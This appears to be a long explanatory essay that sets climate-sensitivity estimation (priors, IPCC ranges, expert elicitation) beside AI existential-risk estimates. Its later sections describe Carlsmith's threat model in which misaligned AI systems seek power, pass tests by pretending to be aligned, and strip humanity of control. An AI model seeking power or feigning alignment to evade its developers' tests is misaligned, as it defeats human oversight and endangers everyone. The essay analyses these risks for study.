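Removing any one line of evidence barely changes the median, so the central estimate of about 3°C doesn't depend on any single line. The upper end is less secure. Sherwood and colleagues concluded from the tests they considered plausible that the 66% range stays within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 5 to 95% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C. They excluded as too extreme the tests that removed all evidence from past climates or all process evidence. Two of those tests give upper limits above 6°C.

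### The dispute over priors

Someone who claims to know nothing about climate sensitivity still has to choose a prior, and more than one prior can express ignorance. The baseline prior treats all values of each feedback as equally probable. This favours low sensitivities because sensitivity is the forcing divided by the feedback parameter. With a forcing of 4 W/m², sensitivities of 2 to 3°C correspond to feedback parameters of 1.33 to 2.0, while sensitivities of 5 to 6°C correspond to only 0.67 to 0.80. The first feedback range is five times as wide, so the lower sensitivities get five times the prior probability.

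The alternative, treating all sensitivities from near 0 to 20°C as equally probable, puts about three quarters of the probability above 5°C before any evidence is considered. It also assumes that the feedbacks offset one another, so learning that ice amplifies warming strongly would be a reason to expect less amplification from clouds. Sherwood and colleagues saw no justification for that inference.

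Changing from the first prior to the second raised the top of the 66% range by 0.6°C and the bottom by 0.2°C. The effect is modest for such different priors because the combined evidence is strong. With the second prior and only recent warming as evidence, corrected for the pattern effect, the 5 to 95% range is 2.8 to 18.6°C, and the upper figure mostly reflects the decision to cut the prior off at 20°C.

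Lewis (2022) criticised the assessment for letting investigators select the prior. His own method computes the prior from how the data relate to the unknown quantity. He also argued that the team had underestimated how well high sensitivities fit the evidence. Correcting this alone would raise the estimate, but his final figures were much lower. Ken Rice (2025), in *Climate Sensitivity* on the blog And Then There's Physics, quotes them as a median of 2.16°C, a 17 to 83% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C, and a 5 to 95% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C, the top of which is barely above the 2020 median.

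Lewis estimated the same quantity from the same kinds of evidence, as he explains in *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (Lewis, 2025). Rice attributes most of the gap between the estimates to different input values. The prior therefore matters less here than one might expect from the argument about it. The main disagreements are over physical quantities that further research can measure better, such as the size of the pattern effect.

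Rice also thinks Lewis should have asked why his answer is so much lower than other experts consider plausible. The world has warmed by about 1.5°C, the energy imbalance has recently exceeded 1 W/m², and the forcing from human activity is still below that of a doubling of CO2. Even at a full doubling, 3.93 W/m², those figures would imply a sensitivity of 2.0°C (3.93 × 1.5 / 2.93), and a smaller forcing implies a higher sensitivity. This is strong evidence against 1.5°C but weaker evidence against values just under 2°C. A natural warm spell in the Pacific contributed to the recent peak, and a sustained warming of 1.3°C would lower the result to 1.7°C.

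Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest criticised Lewis's re-estimate in 2024, and he rejected their criticisms the following year. Critics object in particular that he cut the forcing from carbon dioxide by 15% without adjusting the feedbacks to match, and that new studies still find a substantial pattern effect. His estimates have moved somewhat towards other researchers' estimates. His earlier paper with Grünwald, *Objectively combining AR5 instrumental period and paleoclimate climate sensitivity evidence* (2017), gave a median of 1.87°C and a 5 to 95% range of 1.1 to 4.05°C.

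### The assessed range from 1979 to 2021

The official range hardly changed for decades, although the evidence behind it and the confidence attached to it did.

| Assessment | Range (best estimate), °C | Probability attached | Reason for the range or the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 (3) | None | Five model runs, with margins for error |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 (2.5) | None | Newer models gave no reason to change the range |
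| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5 (2.5) | None | No change |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5 (none) | "Likely", then defined as 66 to 90% | Same range, now with a likelihood word |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 (3) | Likely, above 66%; below 1.5 very unlikely | Observed warming and past climates began to supplement models |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 (none) | Likely, at least 66%; above 6 very unlikely | Studies of recent warming gave low values and disagreed with other evidence |
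| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 (3) | Likely, at least 66%; 2–5 very likely, at least 90% | Better understanding of clouds and the pattern effect, and lines of evidence that now agreed |

In 2013, the IPCC widened its range by lowering the bottom end, and it gave no best estimate because the lines of evidence disagreed. A series of energy-budget studies using longer temperature and ocean records and new forcing estimates had found low sensitivity, while climate models and evidence from past climates still suggested higher values. Much of that disagreement later turned out to come from aerosols and the pattern effect.

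Lewis notes that the 2020 assessment strongly influenced the IPCC's 2021 range, including the increase in its lower limit from 1.5 to 2.5°C. Sherwood and colleagues gave the old range of 1.5 to 4.5°C a 93% probability, well above the 66% that "likely" requires. They left almost no probability below 1.5°C but 7% above 4.5°C, or up to 18% in tests they considered plausible. Four decades of work had therefore done far more to exclude mild outcomes than severe ones. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) still describes the range as large despite advances in combining evidence.

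### How past projections turned out

A range for equilibrium sensitivity cannot be checked directly within a few decades because the ocean takes centuries to adjust. The climate models used to estimate sensitivity also predict warming over shorter periods, and many of those predictions are now old enough to test. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and three co-authors, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observations within the margin of error.

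A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the modellers misjudged future emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather's team also compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. On that test, 14 of the 17 projections matched observations. Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, was too warm in its middle scenario largely because methane and ozone-depleting gases increased less than he had assumed.

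These predictions were made before the data existed, so nobody could have adjusted the models to fit. They support the models' response over decades but are weaker evidence about equilibrium sensitivity, because a sensitive model with strong aerosol cooling can produce the same 20th-century warming as a less sensitive model with weak cooling.

### Estimates since the record heat of 2023 and 2024

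The years 2023 and 2024 were the warmest on record at the time, and 2024 was the first year to exceed 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. James Hansen, whose model had supplied the top of the 1979 range, argued in 2025 that equilibrium sensitivity is about 4.5°C, which is above the IPCC's likely range but inside its very likely range. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that his argument relies on the Earth having become darker and absorbing more sunlight, which he takes as a sign of a strong amplifying feedback. They also cite a 2024 study that estimated sensitivity at 2.2°C, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 3.0°C, after allowing for aerosols and the pattern effect.

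Satellite measurements confirm that the planet is gaining heat faster. Douville and Allan (2026) report in *Constraints on Climate Change Stabilization Based on Observations of Earth's Energy Imbalance* that the imbalance has more than doubled in recent decades and has grown much faster than models simulated. Most of the recent increase comes from extra absorbed sunlight, mainly because clouds have changed. The implications for sensitivity depend on the cause. If warming thinned the clouds, the change is a feedback and sensitivity may be high, whereas if cleaner air thinned them, the change is a forcing that will end once the aerosols are gone. Natural variation may also have contributed, and Douville and Allan caution that the recent change may not represent the long-term response of clouds.

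They also point out that, paradoxically, most models underestimate the growth in the imbalance but overestimate surface warming. The first error suggests that the Earth is more sensitive than the typical model, and the second suggests that it is less sensitive.

Two studies from 2026 used the new data to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, not the eventual warming. The IPCC's very likely range for it is 1.2 to 2.4°C. Boardman and colleagues plotted the transient responses of 31 climate models against their simulated warming since about 1980. The models fall roughly along a line, so the team could use it to estimate the transient response from the observed warming. With data up to 2024, they estimated 1.81°C, with a very likely range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Adding the years after 2019 raised the central value only slightly, and the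 team saw no case for revising the range upwards.

An anonymous referee, whose review accompanies Boardman's article, objected that averaging temperatures over 11 years dilutes the two years the study was about. Boardman reports in the published version that using a five-year average made no significant difference. The referee also warned against treating agreement with the IPCC as independent confirmation, because the IPCC had drawn on earlier studies of the same kind.

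In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, a preprint that had not been peer-reviewed, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) estimated a higher transient response of 1.9 to 2.6°C. They applied a similar method to surface temperature and then to the satellite record, separating absorbed sunlight from escaping heat. Surface warming from 1981 to 2024 gave 1.2 to 2.2°C and the satellite data for 2001 to 2024 gave 1.8 to 3.0°C, but no model reproduced both trends.

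They then removed an estimate of natural variability, which had cooled the surface in the earlier part of the record, and restricted both calculations to the years since 2001. The best estimate from temperature rose to 2.0°C, against about 2.4°C from the satellites, and the two became compatible. Their revised range reflects this overlap. The estimates agreed better partly because the temperature record was shorter, which gives a few unusual years more influence on the result.

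The two transient ranges overlap between 1.9 and 2.33°C, so the studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both derive their estimates from a relationship across climate models, so an error shared by the models would also affect the estimates. Gyuleva and colleagues found that differences between models add more uncertainty to the satellite estimate than natural variability. They concluded that 24 years of satellite data are already enough for the method, and that a longer record will not make the signal clearer.

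## Expert judgement inside the climate estimate

The two teams that estimated the transient response in 2026 reached different conclusions partly because they chose different years and accounted for natural variability differently. Every estimate of climate sensitivity involves choices like these. The evidence comes from several fields, and Sherwood and colleagues note that individual scientists generally understand only one or a few of them fully. Someone still has to decide how much to trust each line of evidence before combining them.

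Because Bayes' rule multiplies the lines of evidence together, overconfidence in a single line can distort the combined result. Each line therefore needs an allowance for unidentified errors, whose size data cannot determine. Sherwood and colleagues write that estimating uncertainty this comprehensively "must ultimately be done subjectively".

The team tried to make these judgements easy to check. They repeated the calculation with more room for surprises, and they described "storylines" that set out everything that would have to be true for sensitivity to be very low or very high. A reader who distrusts the team's probabilities can judge how plausible the storylines are. The team advises more caution about the 5 to 95% range than about the 66% range.

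### Why the range stayed the same for so long

Charney's panel gave no probability for its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, and by 2013 the IPCC was calling the same range "likely".

In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), Jeroen van der Sluijs and three co-authors argued that the climate sensitivity range had lasted because scientists reinterpreted it, instead of revising it, as climate science changed greatly after 1979. The fixed numbers anchored policy by giving scientists and officials a common reference point, even when the two groups understood it differently.

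Lahn's *Boundary Objects* traces how climate sensitivity acquired this role. Modellers first used it to compare their models, by doubling the carbon dioxide in each and seeing how much it warmed. Scientists then used it in early assessments to tell policymakers how much warming to expect. In 1995 Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, made the range one of his main messages to governments at the first conference of the UN climate convention, in Berlin. Policymakers came to treat climate sensitivity as a measurable property of the Earth, and their interest created demand for research to narrow the range.

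This history explains why a stable range was useful, but it does not prove that usefulness kept the range stable. Proof would require a case in which the authors kept the old numbers despite evidence for different ones. The lower end is unlikely to provide such a case, because the IPCC raised it to 2°C in 2007 and lowered it again in 2013 when new studies gave low values. Anchoring is more plausible at the upper end, which stayed at 4.5°C from 1979 to 2013.

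The climate scientist Andrew Dessler explains the unchanged numbers differently. He told Hausfather that there was a great deal Charney's panel did not know, and that its estimate of uncertainty was "way, way too small". Since then, scientists have learned more about the climate and become better at judging what they don't know. He thinks the better judgement of uncertainty has largely hidden the progress in understanding.

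Experts tend to set their ranges too narrowly. When people estimate quantities with known values, 20 to 45% of the true values typically fall outside ranges they were 98% sure of. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found that physicists had also understated the uncertainty in their measurements of constants such as the speed of light.

Whether Charney's panel made this mistake depends on the probability it had in mind. If that probability was near the 50% minimum that Hansen recalls, the panel claimed much less than a modern reader might assume.

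Uncertainty can also shrink considerably while the published range stays the same. If the uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 3°C, a 50% chance of a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C would mean a standard deviation of 2.2°C, and a 66% chance would mean 1.6°C. Sherwood and colleagues gave the old range a 93% chance, which would mean about 0.8°C. The true distribution is lopsided, so these figures are rough, but they show how uncertainty could fall by more than half.

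Dessler's explanation and the anchoring argument can both be right. It would be odd for gains in knowledge and corrections for overconfidence to have cancelled exactly in one assessment after another, but less so when assessors round to the nearest half degree and have a reason to round towards an existing number.

### How IPCC authors state their uncertainty

In the IPCC's guidance on uncertainty, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups can converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier values. They suggest that each author write down a personal assessment before the discussion starts.

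The guidance separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they choose a confidence level from very low to very high, without using a formula.

Likelihood is the probability that a finding is true. Authors normally state a likelihood only when they have high confidence in the finding, and if they state one with lower confidence, they say so. The 2013 statements in the table come from that year's assessment, as quoted by Undorf, Pulkkinen and colleagues (2022) in *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?*

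| IPCC assessment | Statement about climate sensitivity | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C | At least 66% | High |
| 2013 | Extremely unlikely below 1°C | At most 5% | High |
| 2013 | Very unlikely above 6°C | At most 10% | Medium |
| 2021 | Very likely between 2 and 5°C | At least 90% | High for the lower end, medium for the upper |

The IPCC's 2013 report gave at most a 10% chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C, but it rated the evidence for this figure as weaker than the evidence for its figure on values below 1°C. People who state a p(doom) seldom rate the evidence behind it separately.

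Authors can also report a range as less certain than the models alone would suggest. In 2013 the IPCC used several dozen climate models to project warming by 2081 to 2100, compared with 1986 to 2005. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the middle 90% of the model results ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C. Treated as a probability distribution for the real climate, those results would imply a 10% chance of warming outside that range. The IPCC called the range only "likely", which allows a chance of up to 34%.

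They did so because the spread of the models is not the same as uncertainty about the real world, a point Undorf and colleagues also stress. If both followed bell curves with the same centre, lowering a range's probability from 90 to 66% would mean that the real uncertainty was about 1.7 times as wide as the models' spread. The authors did not calculate that factor; they judged "very likely" too strong and used the next category down.

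The 2021 range also depended on judgement at the last step. The 2021 assessment says that the lines of evidence could be combined formally with Bayesian statistics, but that this is complex and requires specifying priors. It instead assessed each line separately and then considered them together. This approach is easy to follow, but it does not determine an exact upper limit, and another team could have chosen a somewhat different limit from the same separate assessments.

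Critics think the search for agreement distorts the result. In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme describes a dispute over the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea-level rise. Hansen argued that the projections were too low because the chapter's authors, to reach agreement, had discounted new and still uncertain research on ice sheets. IPCC rules allow formal minority reports on the summaries for policymakers, but participants rarely use them. Van der Sluijs (2010) later argued that the IPCC's consensus approach gives dissent too little exposure.

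### What climate scientists say when interviewed separately

Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, makes such disagreements visible. Researchers usually interview the specialists one at a time. They often ask for extreme values before the most likely one, then ask how the truth could be even more extreme. This helps counter people's tendency to start from a best guess and stay too close to it. Such interviews can take hours, far longer than the questionnaires used in most surveys of AI researchers.

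In *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists. Most of them gave broadly similar probability distributions for climate sensitivity. One scientist put it well below 1°C, with little uncertainty, and so almost ruled out the values the others thought most likely. On other questions, the 16 disagreed more than a reader of consensus reports would have expected.

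Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists face to face for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010). The interviews covered three scenarios in which radiative forcing levelled off at different values. All 14 scientists named clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future temperatures.

The scientists agreed less about the amount of warming. For a moderate increase in forcing by 2050, their median estimates of warming since 2000 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C. Some of their interquartile ranges, which cover the middle 50% of each scientist's distribution, did not overlap. Because everyone was given the same forcing, they were disagreeing about the climate, not about future emissions.

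Ten of the 14 scientists also gave more than a 17% chance that equilibrium sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. Zickfeld and colleagues chose 17% because the IPCC's "likely" range then ended at 4.5°C and left up to about a third of the probability outside, half of it above the range. Most therefore thought high values more probable than this reading of the IPCC range implied, and an official consensus may have hidden their concern. The evidence assembled by 2020 gave them limited support, since Sherwood and colleagues' main calculation gave only a 7% chance of a value above 4.5°C.

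Experts asked for a probability will usually give one, whether or not it describes what they believe. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2013), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, tested this by asking climate scientists to make choices that depended on the value of climate sensitivity. Suppose a scientist can bet that sensitivity is above 3°C, bet that it is not, or take a lottery with a known 50% chance of the same prize. If she prefers the lottery to either bet, she seems to give each possibility less than a 50% chance. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%, so no single probability can explain her choices.

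A non-negligible share of the scientists made inconsistent choices of this kind because their knowledge was ambiguous, and a single probability distribution cannot express that ambiguity. Millner and colleagues expected the problem to be worse for quantities that have been studied less. Their result weakens the case for treating every elicited distribution as a full account of what a scientist knows, but it does not undermine the physical evidence.

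The interviews also produce no new evidence about the climate. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan warns against using elicitation as a cheap alternative to the necessary science. He argues in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) that it can be a valuable addition to other evidence when a decision cannot wait, but that on some topics nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction.

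### Value judgements in the estimate

Undorf and colleagues followed a model-based assessment of climate sensitivity from the choice of question to the published result, and found that value judgements were relevant at every step. Some of these values are scientific, such as a preference for simple models or accurate predictions. Others are moral, political or social, such as a concern for people who would suffer if scientists underestimated the warming.

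Modellers use judgement when they adjust a model to match observations. Most groups adjust other features and accept the sensitivity that results. One group instead chose a target sensitivity and adjusted its model to reach it. That can make the model more useful for studying the effects of warming, but its sensitivity is then no longer independent evidence about the real climate. If a group decides not to publish a version with a very high sensitivity, the published models will agree more closely than the full set that groups built.

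Researchers also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk. Wrongly ruling out a sensitivity of 5°C may leave governments unprepared for severe warming, while wrongly keeping it may encourage unnecessary spending. How much evidence researchers should demand depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Undorf and colleagues think moral values can legitimately inform this decision, and that scientists can legitimately look especially hard at very high or very low results. However, if scientists scrutinise outlying results more than results that match expectations, errors that push results towards expectations are more likely to go unnoticed.

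The climate scientist Rowan Sutton has argued that calling an outcome "very unlikely" encourages policymakers to ignore it. On the IPCC's scale, a 9% chance can be called "very unlikely", though it is only slightly below the figure that caused so much alarm when Hubinger applied it to human extinction.

Repeating a calculation with different assumptions does not remove these judgements, because researchers must decide which assumptions to try. Sherwood and colleagues, for example, set aside their most extreme tests. More formal methods also depend on judgement, since someone must select the priors and the studies to include.

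Undorf and colleagues give 13 examples of choices that can involve values, but they do not estimate how far each one moved the range. Their analysis shows where bias could enter, without showing that it did. They do not think that values make the science unreliable, but they warn that values could steer research towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

Other scientists can look for that kind of bias because they can examine the evidence being judged. Majszak and Jebeile (2023) point out that climate scientists produce expert judgement largely for one another and use it alongside models and measurements. When Lewis disagreed with the 2020 assessment, he could replace particular inputs and recalculate the result, and his critics could say which replacements they thought were wrong.

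The evidence could also have contradicted the judgements. Conflicting lines of evidence had already led the IPCC to lower the bottom of its range in 2013. If the last ice age had turned out to be much colder, the IPCC would have struggled to defend 4°C as the top of its likely range in 2021.

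## Step-by-step arguments as a source of AI risk estimates

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks arguments about AI catastrophe lack a check of this kind. In a 2023 interview on the podcast EconTalk, he said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world would end. As far as he could tell, nobody had made one in about 20 years of serious discussion. Cowen argued that people who fear climate change or a pandemic can point to models. Critics can examine the assumptions of those models, and researchers test the results against data. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that quotes the interview, links to a prediction market on whether he would acknowledge such a model by October 2023.

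Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates were very common. One paper suggested that one way of building AI could cut the risk to about 0.05%. Another gave a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years and assumed that such AI would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. Bareis and colleagues object that such figures carry an "aura of perceived objectivity". They also found that almost none of the papers considered the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on. Cowen, who wants more modelling, and Bareis and colleagues, who want less calculation, both object to numbers with little connection to evidence.

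In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay posted under the pseudonym Froolow, Bates looked for arguments that set out every step to catastrophe and gave each one a probability. Bates searched two online forums where much of the debate takes place and found only one such argument, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, along with ten reviews that put different numbers into Carlsmith's steps.

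### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands its situation may therefore try to gain money, computing power or influence, even if nobody gave it power as a goal. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking system would work against the people who tried to stop it.

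His argument is about "APS" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they accurately represent what they would gain from power over people. He calls a system misaligned if faults in its objectives lead it to seek power in ways that nobody intended.

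Each probability below is conditional on all the earlier premises being true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all the premises come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
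| 4. Some misaligned systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65% for the first premise is a personal forecast that draws on other research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. He does not argue for it in the report and invites readers to substitute their own figure. He gives the second premise 80% because many useful tasks seem to require planning and an understanding of the world, and because these abilities may also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. Most of the remaining 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised programs do these tasks instead.

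Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge. Developers select systems for good measured behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the objectives behind it. A system may therefore do well in training and seek power later, in circumstances that its developers never tested. But developers have until 2070 to make progress, and penalising any power-seeking they observe during training may help a lot. A system could pass its tests by pretending to be aligned, but Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behaviour that developers will probably be looking for.

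If the second and third premises are true, misaligned systems will be tempting to use. Some companies and governments will be less careful than others, and their rivals will feel pressure to keep up. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination and cites climate change as a comparison. He still gives a 35% chance that the fourth premise is false, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give warning. Everyone involved would also have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that costs a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

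Even damage on this scale would fall far short of the loss of all human power. To cause that, AI systems would need computing power, money and control of infrastructure while people were trying to stop them. Factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and large facilities are hard to hide. Governments could also respond with recalls, treaties or bans, just as several countries cut back nuclear power after accidents. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the outlook would be dire once damage reached this scale, and he gives the fifth premise 40%. He admits he has not thought much about the sixth.

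The fourth and fifth premises concern governments, companies and markets as much as computers. Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, told Georgia Tech that computer scientists often aren't good judges of a technology's social and political implications. If he is right, their opinions deserve less weight on these two premises than on the third.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates could find no revised figures for the individual premises. With the original figures, the estimate would reach only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain, so faster progress in AI is not enough to explain the increase. Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about controlling the systems or about how people would respond, unless he was giving more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

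### How small disagreements multiply

Two people can agree with most of Carlsmith's reasoning and still reach very different overall probabilities. In this table, one person gives every premise a probability 10 percentage points lower than Carlsmith does. The other gives each premise a probability 10 points higher, except the last, which is capped at 99%.

| Premise | Less worried | Carlsmith | More worried |
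|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 99% |
| Product | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |

The totals differ nearly eightfold. If the estimates for each premise differed by 15 points, with the same limit on the last premise, the totals would be 0.8% and 18%. Using his own low and high figures, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

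The same change in percentage points affects the total more when a premise has a low probability. Raising the third premise from 40 to 50% increases the total by a quarter, to 6.4%, while making the last premise certain adds only 0.3 percentage points. Research on how hard alignment is, or on whether people could recover from a large failure, could therefore change the result far more than further work on the last premise. Bates similarly considers the difficulty of alignment the best early sign of whether the risk is high or low, and thinks it has had too little quantitative study.

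Two people who fill in Carlsmith's table can find which premises they disagree on, much as Hansen's group found where its model differed from Manabe's by comparing the two. Settling the disagreement is harder, because nobody has yet measured anything that would show whether 30% or 50% is the better figure for the fifth premise.

### Does a long chain make the risk look too low?

People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the overall probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps at 90% each give an overall probability of 53%, and twelve give 28%, even if the twelve are only the original six each split in two. The number of steps is largely a matter of choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) divides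 much the same argument differently, and lists as a separate precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

In an online discussion of his report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim undivided has the opposite danger, because people may overlook how many things have to happen for it to be true. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

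Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for their estimates both ways. Their average answers for six similar steps multiplied to 18.7%, while their direct estimates of the same risk averaged 23.2%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. These are all higher than Carlsmith's 5%, partly because the survey assumed that human-level AI had been invented and set no deadline. The direct estimates were higher in both groups, which fits the objection, but the sample was small and Bates regards the two methods as roughly in agreement.

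The premises may also be linked. Multiplying conditional probabilities is still correct then, but only if people estimate each one by imagining a world in which the earlier premises have come true. Suppose misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Testing, regulation or ordinary caution must have failed, and the same weaknesses could make recovery less likely. Someone who pictured today's institutions in good working order would give the fifth premise too low a probability. Damage on that scale could also make recovery more likely, by frightening governments into acting. Carlsmith recognises the problem but has no reliable way to correct for it.

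Carlsmith's 5% estimate leaves out some catastrophes. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity even without strong incentives, and less capable systems might also seek power. He therefore calls the estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. It also excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power, so it is not a complete p(doom).

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects that Carlsmith's argument treats survival as the default. The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he suspects that Carlsmith's framing leads people to estimates that are too low. The choice of default can matter more than any of the inputs. Suppose six things each have an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before.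 The probability of catastrophe is 26% if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if survival does.

A list of requirements for survival can mislead in the other direction, because humanity has usually got through dangers without a complete plan. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the project Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), presents both views and treats the choice between them as another uncertainty. That choice depends heavily on whether a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. If so, every developer has to avoid causing one, and Soares's framing fits better. Carlsmith's framing fits better if other people and AI systems could contain the damage.

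None of these corrections would supply the data that Cowen asked for. The figure for ice in the climate table rests on physics and satellite records, while Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise rests on how he weighs the arguments. He says that the premises are too imprecise for a forecasting contest and that readers should treat the numbers as tentative. He gives numbers because they show disagreements that a phrase like "significant risk" would hide. This is a good reason to state a probability but not to rely on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are too poorly grounded to guide policy.

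### What simulation adds

The MTAIR project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. Users enter their own probability for each of the six steps and see the resulting overall probability. They can also give weight to "outside view" arguments, which judge the risk from broad comparisons, such as what happens to a species when a more capable one appears. The model includes estimates from other AI safety researchers, whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review the report. The reviewers' median overall estimate was 9.15%, but their estimates varied very widely. A few were reluctant to accept the six steps and gave no overall estimate.

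The model fits a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise. It then draws one value from each of the six distributions, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. About half of the products are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%.

The middle of this simulated range is far below the reviewers' actual median, probably because the model draws the six values independently. A simulated expert may combine a very low answer on timing with high answers on everything else, and one very low answer is enough to make the product small. Real people who are more worried about one premise are probably more worried about the others too.

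Bates applied a similar method to the survey answers. The average answers implied a risk of 18.7%, but after accounting for their spread, Bates reported a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3%.

A smaller example shows how more uncertainty can make a catastrophe seem less likely. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a 50% chance, so its probability is 25%. Now suppose instead that half of experts give each step a 10% chance and the other half give it 90%. Drawing an estimate for each step independently and multiplying the two gives four equally likely results: 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median falls to 9%, but the mean is still 25%.

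The same thing happens with Carlsmith's own figures. As the MTAIR article shows, spreading out the value for each premise lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely changes. The reason is a standard formula for the mean of a product,

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero, and the mean of the product is simply the product of the means. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, so the article calls the apparent fall in risk an illusion. If the argument listed conditions for survival instead, the same uncertainty would make catastrophe look more likely.

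The MTAIR model sets the covariance to zero, although the article accepts that it probably isn't zero. This assumption can also affect the mean. If the experts in the small example who say 10% for one step also say 10% for the other, the only possible products are 1% and 81%, and the mean rises to 41%.

Bates defends the low figure differently, by treating the simulated results as possible worlds. In most of these worlds the risk is small, and in a few it is very large, so research should try to find out which kind we live in. This advice is sensible if the spread reflects facts about AI that research could uncover, but the spread in the survey comes from differences between 42 people's opinions. It shows how often their answers combine to give a low number, not how likely the real risk is to be low.

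These simulations calculate the consequences of a set of opinions, whereas a general circulation model calculates the consequences of physical laws and can produce results that surprise the people who built it. The simulations are useful for showing how much people disagree and about which premises. But if the reviewers share a mistake about alignment, it will carry over to every simulated expert, and drawing more samples won't remove it.

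### When the structure is wrong

Both simulations keep Carlsmith's steps and vary only the numbers. Froolow later changed one of the steps, allowing the alignment problem to be solved either before or after dangerous AI arrives. This structural change alone reduced the estimated risk by about a third.

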